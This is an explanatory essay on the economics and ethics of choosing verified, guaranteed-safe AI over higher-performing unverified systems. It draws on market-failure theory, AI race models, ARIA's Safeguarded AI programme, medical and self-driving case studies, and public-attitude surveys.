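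American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually avoid liability by insisting that their machines were secure and blaming the customer. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, according to Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*. They attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. A comparison of two countries can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that spending on security doesn't necessarily mean a company wants security that works.

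Buyers have even less reason to pay for protection when the victims are strangers. Around 2000, a typical computer virus used the infected machine to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. Anderson and Moore cite the economist Hal Varian's observation that consumers might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to stop an attack on someone else.

Insurance can preserve or remove a buyer's incentive to choose the verified product, depending on how premiums are set. Suppose a buyer who bears all the harm insures against it. If the insurer charges 20 for the unverified product and nothing for the verified one, the buyer still chooses the verified one. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges the same for both, the buyer chooses the better performer. The discount for verification has to exceed 10 for the buyer to switch, and an insurer needs claims data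 to justify it. For rare failures, those data take as long to collect as any other safety record.

Insurers also avoid risks that strike many customers at once. Anderson and Moore give the example of a computer worm, and doubt that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable for flaws in its software. A company selling one AI model to millions of users would pose the same problem for an insurer, because a single flaw could produce all the claims in the same week.

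### Buyers who cannot judge a guarantee

So far the buyer has known which product is really verified. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can stop entirely when only the seller knows the quality. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth ¾p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody trades at any price.

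Akerlof argued that the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one who paid for it, and the same applies to assurance. Suppose buyers bear all the harm, so a verified product is worth 90 to them and an unverified one 80. If they believe that a fraction q of the products sold as verified really are, they will pay at most 10q extra for the label. If a real proof costs the maker 6 per product and half the claims are true, makers can charge at most 5 extra, so honest makers lose money and stop verifying their products. Even if every claim were true initially, any maker could save 6 per product by faking the proof.

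Buyers can check a formal proof with a proof checker, but few can judge whether the specification covers the failures that matter or whether the proof applies to the product on sale.

Certificates are the usual remedy, but they can have the same problem. In another review, Anderson and Moore write that some evaluation schemes are so badly run that approved products are less secure than random ones. Britain's market in AI assurance, mostly services such as audits and risk assessments, was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) calls the quality of that assurance "currently unclear". So customers do pay for assurance they can't easily judge, which wouldn't happen in Akerlof's extreme case. Some may be buying protection from regulators or from bad publicity.

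An earlier government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), says that demand is limited because customers have a poor understanding of AI's risks, the relevant rules and the value of assurance. Price and delay also limit demand. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey which found that certification under Common Criteria, the computer-security standard, took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost.

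Better information helps, though less than one might expect. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its training data, was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Participants who saw both measures avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. They earned about a fifth less than they could have. People evidently don't always use a system they know is good, and a maker of verified systems could face the same reluctance.

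*Economics*, a textbook chapter on computer security, opens with a remark by Earl Boebert that society increasingly needs high-assurance software, and "market forces are never going to provide it." Amazon's verified cryptography is a counterexample, but Amazon had reasons to adopt it that few software buyers share. Amazon runs the code itself, so a flaw would damage its own business, and its engineers can judge the proofs. The verified version was also faster, so Amazon didn't have to choose between verification and performance.

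### A model of racing developers

Developers also choose how much assurance to offer, and a rival may be about to release a better product. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

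A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its chance of success falls by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

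s = μ / en

or at complete safety if that comes out above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

When everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. It would then get slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

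The table applies the model's formulas to four races.

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. With less enmity, as in the last row, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own, but it is still safest when no team knows any capabilities, including its own.

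The main criticism concerns the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the two-team model to allow for it. If the teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, not enmity, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5 and 98 percent if m is 20. When luck matters more, cutting corners buys less, so both teams are usually safer. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. Physicists in rival countries published important findings on fission while nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build, and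 American scientists became secretive as success looked more likely.

In the original model, also, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause one too, because each team then gets less benefit from its own caution. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more optimistic about races between rivals that are only moderately hostile. In their model of such races, the rival that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

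A more serious limitation for the choice between verified and unverified systems is that these models leave out customers, courts and regulators, and assume that safety always reduces performance. A company that sells a product every year can lose one round and recover, and an accident can end its business, as happened to Cruise. The percentages in the table are therefore not forecasts for AI. However, the models explain why a developer who would like to offer a guarantee might not risk the delay. They don't apply to a proof that makes a product faster, since a developer would want that proof even in the most hostile race.

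### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to test whether anyone would use guaranteed AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a checker had accepted a proof about its behaviour. By its end, the programme was meant to show that such a system could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, where full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included electricity grids and clinical trials.

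The thesis lists two objections this was meant to answer. One was that a provably safe system could not compete economically, so the machine-learning strand would train a controller that outperformed uncertified ones in simulation. The other was that "no one would really use" such systems, so the applications strand would get an organisation to run a guaranteed system in production.

Dalrymple thought guaranteed AI could be useful without matching everything unrestricted AI could do. If it offered more than 5 percent of the economic value, and could make more powerful AI safe within 15 years, the main players might find it rational to agree to use only guaranteed systems in the meantime. According to an accessible version of the thesis, the perception at the time was 3 percent and 30 years, and Dalrymple hoped a successful programme would shift it to 6 percent and 13 years. These numbers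 come from a simplified game, and the agreement depends on every major player believing them.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said general AI models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. It moved the strand's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

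In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for guaranteed systems in physical settings such as power grids, and shifted its applications work to cybersecurity, where it judged the need for guaranteed tools most urgent. The programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, again cites rapid progress. ARIA had designed the programme on the hypothesis that developers might not make the riskiest AI openly available, which it now considers false.

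Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

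These reasons do not include customers refusing a guaranteed system. ARIA cancelled the competition to build the controller before it had chosen a team, and dropped the planned round for physical systems before it could bring any of them into production. Some smaller projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains about where guaranteed AI would be useful, but the interviews did not test whether anyone would buy it.

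The loss of hope for a consensus is the closest thing to evidence about demand. It could mean that governments and AI companies don't want guarantees badly enough to accept the restrictions, or only that AI is advancing faster than they can negotiate. The cancelled machine-learning strand is weak evidence either way, because ARIA expected general models to do that work and spent the money on verification tools instead.

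Ammann also recognises the information problem, writing that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Anyone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in question. The programme is therefore funding work on how organisations can check each other's proofs, in some cases without seeing confidential details.

### A billion users and no verified rival

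General AI models now have more than a billion users, although nobody has proved that they behave safely. Developers rely on several layers of imperfect safeguards. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still get past these safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists verification as a research problem.

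No one could have chosen a verified general assistant, because none existed and current proof tools could not have produced one. The public's choices are therefore not evidence that it doesn't care about guarantees. If the verified product is removed from the example of the two products, the buyer compares 100 − 20x with nothing and takes the unverified product at any value of x, including 1, so we can't infer from the purchase what the buyer would have paid for a proof.

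Mass adoption shows that a product can succeed without a guarantee, which weakens a developer's commercial reason to delay a release while seeking one. It also makes it harder for any future verified assistant to attract users, since it would have to win over people who already use a capable assistant, mostly without disaster.

Software is more likely to provide a fair test of demand for guarantees. AI can now write both a program and a proof about it, so a company could offer customers the same program with or without the proof, at different prices. A bank that has to pay for its own failures might buy the proof. A maker of cheap internet-connected cameras might not, because flaws in its cameras mostly help criminals attack other people.

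## Arguments for performance first and for verification first

Sales can show how much a bank or a camera maker will pay for a proof, but not which system it should choose. *Performance first* is the view that deployers should use the system with the best measured results, whether or not anyone has verified it. *Verification first* is the view that deployers should insist on a proof or a comparable formal assurance where failures could be serious, even if average results suffer.

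### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer. They could choose between an AI surgeon that cured 90 percent of its patients but could not explain how it worked, and a human surgeon who cured 80 percent. Hinton asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

In a 2018 interview quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Hinton said that a rule requiring explanations from AI systems would be a disaster. People can't explain much of what they do either. Hinton's example, in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, is a handwritten number, which both people and neural networks can recognise without being able to say how.

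The argument behind the question has four premises:

1. The AI surgeon cures more patients than the human one.
2. It will do the same for the patients who choose it next.
3. Nothing else about the two surgeons matters enough to outweigh the extra cures.
4. Patients should be free to choose the treatment that gives them the best chance.

If all four are true, the law should not ban the AI surgeon. This conclusion is modest because it doesn't require anyone to use the AI.

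Neither of Hinton's surgeons is verified. Suppose we replace the human surgeon with a robot that cures 80 percent of its patients and is proven never to cut outside the area a doctor has marked. The 80 percent already accounts for any deaths prevented by staying inside that area. A patient who knows both cure rates for certain, and cares only about being cured, gains nothing more from the proof. The proof is worth something only if the AI surgeon's 90 percent cure rate is in doubt or if something besides the cure rate matters.

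Hinton assumes that the AI cures more patients. A hospital would need a trial to establish this, because past results can mislead. If the AI and the human surgeon each cured 95 percent of early cancers and 60 percent of late ones, the AI could still have an overall cure rate of 90 percent and the human 80 percent because the AI had treated a larger share of early cancers.

Even a real advantage may not carry over to new patients. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images. The word identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with what the X-ray showed. Such a network can score well in the hospitals that supplied its data and do worse in one with different equipment.

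The larger the AI surgeon's lead in its trial, the more its results can worsen before the human becomes the better choice. Suppose the AI cures only half of the patients with a condition that was rare in its trial and 90 percent of everyone else, while the human cures 80 percent of both groups. The AI is still the better choice unless more than a quarter of its new patients have that condition. If the human instead cured 89 percent of both groups, the AI would lose its lead if just one new patient in forty had the condition.

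The premise that only the cure rate matters is questionable, because a cure rate counts all failures the same. If the patients the AI fails to cure die on the operating table, while those the human fails to cure live for years with a cancer that doctors can treat again, a patient could reasonably prefer the human.

It is easy to accept that an adult with cancer should be free to choose between the two kinds of system, but a pedestrian has no say in which software is driving the car.

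### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems by comparing them with ordinary medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it works. London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medicine rightly accepts treatments that trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows the mechanism.
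2. When doctors have trusted a plausible theory over trials, patients have often suffered.
3. An opaque prediction system is like such a treatment in the ways that matter.
4. So doctors should judge it by careful tests of its results and not demand an explanation.

The second premise has good historical support. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but trials later showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer than those who did not. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if those models are less accurate and bring patients no other benefit.

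The same history is a reason not to deploy a system just because it scored well on a benchmark. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there. London therefore wants hospitals to use opaque systems only for the specific tasks they have been tested on, and only after trials that compare patient outcomes with those under standard care. Many of the sepsis models in American hospitals would not have met that standard.

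The comparison with drugs is also weaker because a trial of a prediction system goes out of date sooner. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a prediction system depends on local records and changes with updates.

London's argument is also weaker against proofs than against explanations. An engineer can prove, without any theory of diabetes, that an insulin pump's software never delivers more than a set dose in an hour. But proving that the patient's glucose will stay in range requires a mathematical model of the patient's body, and London's doubts about medical theories apply fully to that model.

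### When using a system changes its results

London discusses a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which matched the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under current practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question.

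But a hospital could easily make that mistake. Suppose pneumonia kills 10 percent of patients without asthma, 5 percent of asthma patients who get intensive care, and 20 percent of asthma patients who don't. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care would move asthma patients to an ordinary ward, where four times as many would die. The network's accuracy figure would no longer be correct once the hospital acted on the predictions. Someone reading the model might have noticed the problem. A trial of the hospital's decisions would also have revealed it, but only after some patients had died.

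Liability can change doctors' behaviour too. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a system that gives no reasons. If the doctor follows the diagnosis, nobody is liable if it is right, and the manufacturer may take some or all of the blame if it is wrong. Doctors therefore have a reason to follow the system even when it is not very accurate, so a hospital could not rely on them to catch its errors.

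Hatherley and co-authors reverse London's charge, arguing that a preference for the most accurate opaque system could itself lead to deaths, because the benefit of a medical system depends on how doctors and patients interpret its output. Whether it does is a factual question that a trial can answer better than either philosophical argument. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) reports a similar view from Babic and colleagues, who would rely on well-designed clinical trials in high-stakes medicine instead of trying to explain black boxes.

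### Lives lost by waiting

The other main argument for performance first is that people die while regulators wait for something better. Its best-known version is in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled 500 futures for self-driving cars in the United States. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

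| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with the average human driver | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early launch saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term. As an argument, this has four premises:

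1. Human drivers kill a great many people every year.
2. Cars that are slightly safer start saving lives at once.
3. Early sales make the cars improve sooner and help more people get used to them.
4. Early crashes will not turn the public against the cars.

Nobody disputes the first premise, since more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The second premise is true but matters little by itself. Cars that are 10 percent safer and cover 5 percent of all miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90 percent safer and cover 80 percent of miles would save about 26,600. So almost all the benefit of launching early comes from reaching that later stage sooner.

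In the early-launch scenario, the cars become about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035. In the other scenario, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040. Wide use therefore speeds up the technology by only about five years here, and most of the extra lives saved come from people starting to buy the cars two decades earlier.

Waymo's record suggests that a company can sharply reduce injury crashes without first selling a mediocre car widely. But reaching 90 percent may be harder than the scenarios assume. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) points out that the common claim that human error causes 94 percent of fatal crashes relies on a loose definition of error. It adds that predictions based on this claim leave out new kinds of crash that the cars may cause.

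The premise about public reaction is the weakest. On the figures above, a backlash that delayed the later stage by a single year would cost as many lives as the early cars save in 144 years. Kalra told RAND that the right answer is probably somewhere between launching cars that are just better than average and waiting for nearly perfect ones. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's spouse was running a self-driving company at the time, and says this did not influence the work.)

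The study compares two performance thresholds and does not cover proofs. If anything, its argument against waiting is stronger when a rule requires a proof, because a regulator who insisted on one for the whole car would still be waiting after somebody had built a car that was 90 percent safer.

### The case for verification first

Guaranteed safe AI, the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues, is one version of verification first. The general argument has six premises:

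1. Some failures are too rare for a record to rule out, yet harmful enough to outweigh a better average.
2. All copies of a system have the same faults, so they can fail together.
3. Some harm is irreversible, which leaves no chance to learn from it.
4. Many of the people at risk never agreed to it, and deployers owe them a justification that somebody can check.
5. A firm standard pushes developers to build systems that meet it.
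6. Verification reduces these dangers more than a good record does.

**Rare catastrophes.** Suppose an unverified system saves 100 more lives a year than a verified one, but each year it has some chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The unverified system is the better choice only if that chance is below 1 percent a year. By the rule of three, a deployer would need 300 years without such an accident to be confident of that. This reasoning applies only where a catastrophe on that scale is possible, so it doesn't apply to a program that recommends reading glasses.

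**Shared faults.** If 1,000 hospitals each use triage software that fails on one day in 1,000, and the failures are independent, about one hospital is affected on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If all the hospitals run the same software and it fails everywhere at once, there are no failures on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day no hospital can take another's patients. The average number of failures is the same, but the harm is much greater when they happen together.

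Shared software has a corresponding advantage, since its maker can correct a fault in every copy overnight, whereas nobody can retrain every surgeon that quickly. But copies of a verified system also share any omission in its specification, so the premise that copies share faults favours verification only for the faults that the proof covers.

**Irreversible harm.** Suppose a hospital's new system would save 10 lives a month but has a 5 percent chance of containing a hidden fault. If the hospital could withdraw the system after the fault had killed 20 people, the expected loss would be one life, and the hospital should start now. If the fault would kill 1,000 people before the hospital could withdraw the system, the expected loss would be 50 lives. It would then be worth delaying two months for a check certain to find the fault, because the system would have saved only 20 people in that time,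 but not a year, when it would have saved 120.

Delay is also irreversible for the patients who die during it, though advocates of caution sometimes write as if waiting kept every option open.

**Some of the people affected did not consent.** Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype each one independently 1 percent of the time, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A defendant who can't see the calculation can't easily show that an error changed the result. The company that sells COMPAS loses nothing if someone stays in prison too long.

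Explanations may matter even more in disputes about ending a patient's treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* notes that families often object because they were not told the real reason for withdrawing treatment, so an accurate system that can't give reasons could make the dispute worse. But it also says that greater accuracy might outweigh this risk.

These examples are good reasons for openness, a right of appeal and compensation, but weaker reasons for a mathematical proof. A proof that COMPAS had computed its score correctly would not help a defendant whose age somebody had mistyped, and a pedestrian's family may care more about whether the carmaker accepts liability than about whether it had a mathematical proof for its system.

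Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would make anyone who introduces an opaque model report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Developers would then have to try to build an interpretable model. A regulator could write the same two rules for verified systems.

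Aviation gives this premise some support, since certification led Reliable Robotics to choose other designs and gave Airbus a reason to try a compiler that had been proved correct. But that compiler took many years to qualify for use in an aircraft. Rudin also accepts that too broad a rule could drive companies away from uses of machine learning that would help people. Pressure works best when developers can meet the standard with some effort, because a standard they can't meet is effectively a ban.

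The argument for verification first fails if the proof covers the wrong property, as the proofs about the early ACAS Xu networks did, so anyone who makes it has to say which catastrophe worries them and why the proof makes that catastrophe less likely.

### Is the accuracy gap real?

Verification first would be easy to accept if it never meant giving up performance. Rudin is often quoted to support the idea that it need not, having called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests, simple models often predict as well as complicated ones.

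Rudin's evidence includes a model that does about as well as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

A program called CORELS found this model by minimising

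(share of past cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS also proves that no other list of rules of the kind it searches has a lower total. This mathematical guarantee covers how well the model fits past cases, not how it will treat the next defendant.

Readable models can even end up more accurate. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them.

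All of this concerns models that people can read, not models with a proof of safe behaviour. The decision tree for balancing a pole was easy to read and still failed from some starting positions. Certified training did reduce accuracy in image recognition, but Amazon's engineers found no performance gap for cryptography. Rudin's claim still suggests that it is useful to measure the gap for the task at hand before accepting worse performance in exchange for a proof.

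### What people say they want

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. Participants considered uses of AI such as allocating vaccines, hiring staff and choosing which standby passengers get a seat. When asked only how important it was that the AI could be explained, they rated this well above "moderately important", whether the AI was right 60 percent or 90 percent of the time.

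The answers changed when people had to choose between accuracy and explainability. In two of the studies, with 112 and 1,344 participants, people moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when lives or scarce resources were at stake.

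In both studies, the average lean was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people must have leaned the other way. The slider also exaggerates the real choice, because nobody would deploy a system that was not at all accurate. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

Two 2026 experiments address similar questions, though neither is an exact replication. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) asked people to compare systems that were equally accurate. About 87 percent could imagine situations in which they would prefer one that reasoned like a human. Most called accuracy essential, while just over a quarter said it was essential that an AI decide as they would with enough time and information. These results match the earlier finding that people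 want both but put accuracy first.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 American job seekers a more realistic choice. They showed them eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems differed at random in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and in five other ways.

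| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 percentage points |
| A human takes part in the decision | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Somebody independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

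People cared about accuracy here too, but having a human involved mattered about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. Applicants valued the right to a second look no more when the system made many mistakes than when it made few. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants value such rights partly for their own sake, not only to correct errors. But the description didn't tell applicants how well the second look worked, so they may have made different assumptions about it.

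The independent audit, the closest of these features to certification, came last. Applicants seem to prefer protections they can use themselves to ones that work in the background. If so, a developer would have trouble attracting the public with a proof. Preferences may also depend on the subject. Citizens' juries that considered the same trade-off put accuracy first in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy.

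None of these experiments offered people a proof, which they might value quite differently from an explanation.

### How safe people want self-driving cars to be

Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Half of the participants answered the same question about a human taxi driver. In the first survey, of 1,745 people, only 11 percent were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than average.

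One reason is that people think highly of their own driving. The median participant believed that if everyone drove as they did, 66 percent of accidents would disappear. The more highly people rated their own driving, the safer they wanted the car to be. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median participant claimed to be safer than 76 percent of American drivers.

In the third study, half of the 1,925 participants were told that most people overrate themselves. Their estimate of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but they demanded almost as much of self-driving cars as before. Across the whole study, participants on average wanted a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent.

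*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), a news report on an earlier study, reports a similar demand. People gave these answers about hypothetical cars, and Shariff and colleagues warn that actual behaviour could be very different. Waymo now has paying passengers, although no one has shown that its cars cut deaths by 75 percent. Those passengers chose to ride, so they may be less demanding than people who don't.

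### Is a stricter standard for machines a bias?

Some of the extra demand is reasonable. A few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate, so most people can be safer than average. Suppose 10 percent of miles are driven by people who crash five times as often as everyone else. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 1.4. A car that is 10 percent safer than average has a rate of 1.26, so a careful driver who switched to it would crash 26 percent more often. The car has to be 29 percent safer than average to match that driver.

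This can't explain the results of the second and third studies, because they asked for a ranking among drivers, and at most half of all drivers can be in the safer half. It also can't explain why people demand more of a machine than of a human taxi driver with the same safety level.

Uncertainty might explain that. The surveys stipulated how safe each driver was, but participants may not have believed it. In real life they would be right to doubt it, because a new system's safety figure is less certain than the figure for human drivers, which rests on trillions of miles. A fault that every car shares can also do more damage than separate human mistakes. It makes sense to ask for a safety margin to cover both risks. A demanding standard may also achieve more for machines than for human drivers, because developers can improve a machine in ways that wouldn't work on a million people.

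Other reasons are harder to defend. Shariff and colleagues describe research on *betrayal aversion*, a particular dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. Participants preferred a vaccine that failed 2 percent of the time to one that failed 1 percent of the time but had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing harm itself. If failure and harm are about equally bad, they accepted nearly twice the total risk to avoid being hurt by the vaccine. A person may make that choice for themselves, but a regulator who made it for everyone would let more people come to harm.

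A margin justified by uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates. If people still ask for the same margin after the cars have driven billions of miles with a good record, they must have another reason. The reason for demanding explanations should be tested too. Hinton and London are right that surgeons can't fully explain their judgement either, so it is inconsistent to reject a machine only because it can't explain itself. But patients can question a surgeon and sue one, and a critic who demands explanations may really be asking for the ability to do the same with a machine.

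### Where the two sides agree

Both sides can accept the same simple comparison if they care only about the number of lives saved. Let G be the lives the unverified system saves each year through better performance, L the number of people its worst failure would kill, and p the amount by which verification would reduce the yearly chance of that failure. The unverified system is better if

G > pL

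The two sides disagree mostly about p, which nobody can measure when failures are rare. Suppose G is 100 and experts' estimates of p range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

| People the worst failure would kill | Expected deaths a year that verification prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 to 1 | Unverified, whichever expert is right |
| 10,000 | 10 to 1,000 | Depends on the expert |
| 10 million | 10,000 to 1 million | Verified, whichever expert is right |

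The two sides can agree on the first and last rows without settling how likely the failure is. If the proof doesn't cover the failure, p is zero and every row favors the performance-first side. If no verified system exists, the last row is a reason to do without the unverified one, provided that p stands for the whole chance of the failure and G for everything people would lose by going without it.

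Advocates of both approaches can also agree when the two systems perform equally well, since a proof is then worth having if it takes few resources to produce. A verified safeguard around an unverified system can bring deployers closer to this situation, because it prevents some of the worst failures and keeps most of the performance.

Supervision can reduce the disagreement in medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* would allow a doctor to use an opaque system if the doctor can independently confirm its answer, much as a writer checks a spelling program's suggestion. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a convincing case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every system that lacks an explanation. This compromise doesn't cover Hinton's AI surgeon, because nobody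 can confirm a cut after the AI has made it.

When supervision isn't possible, a small trial may be acceptable to both sides. A hospital could offer the AI surgeon to 50 patients who know the risks and have no better option, check the results and stop if they are bad. Those patients benefit early from its performance, and a hidden fault can harm only a few people. This works only if somebody can stop the system in time. That is possible for a surgeon that treats one patient after another, but may not be for software that millions of people install on the same day.
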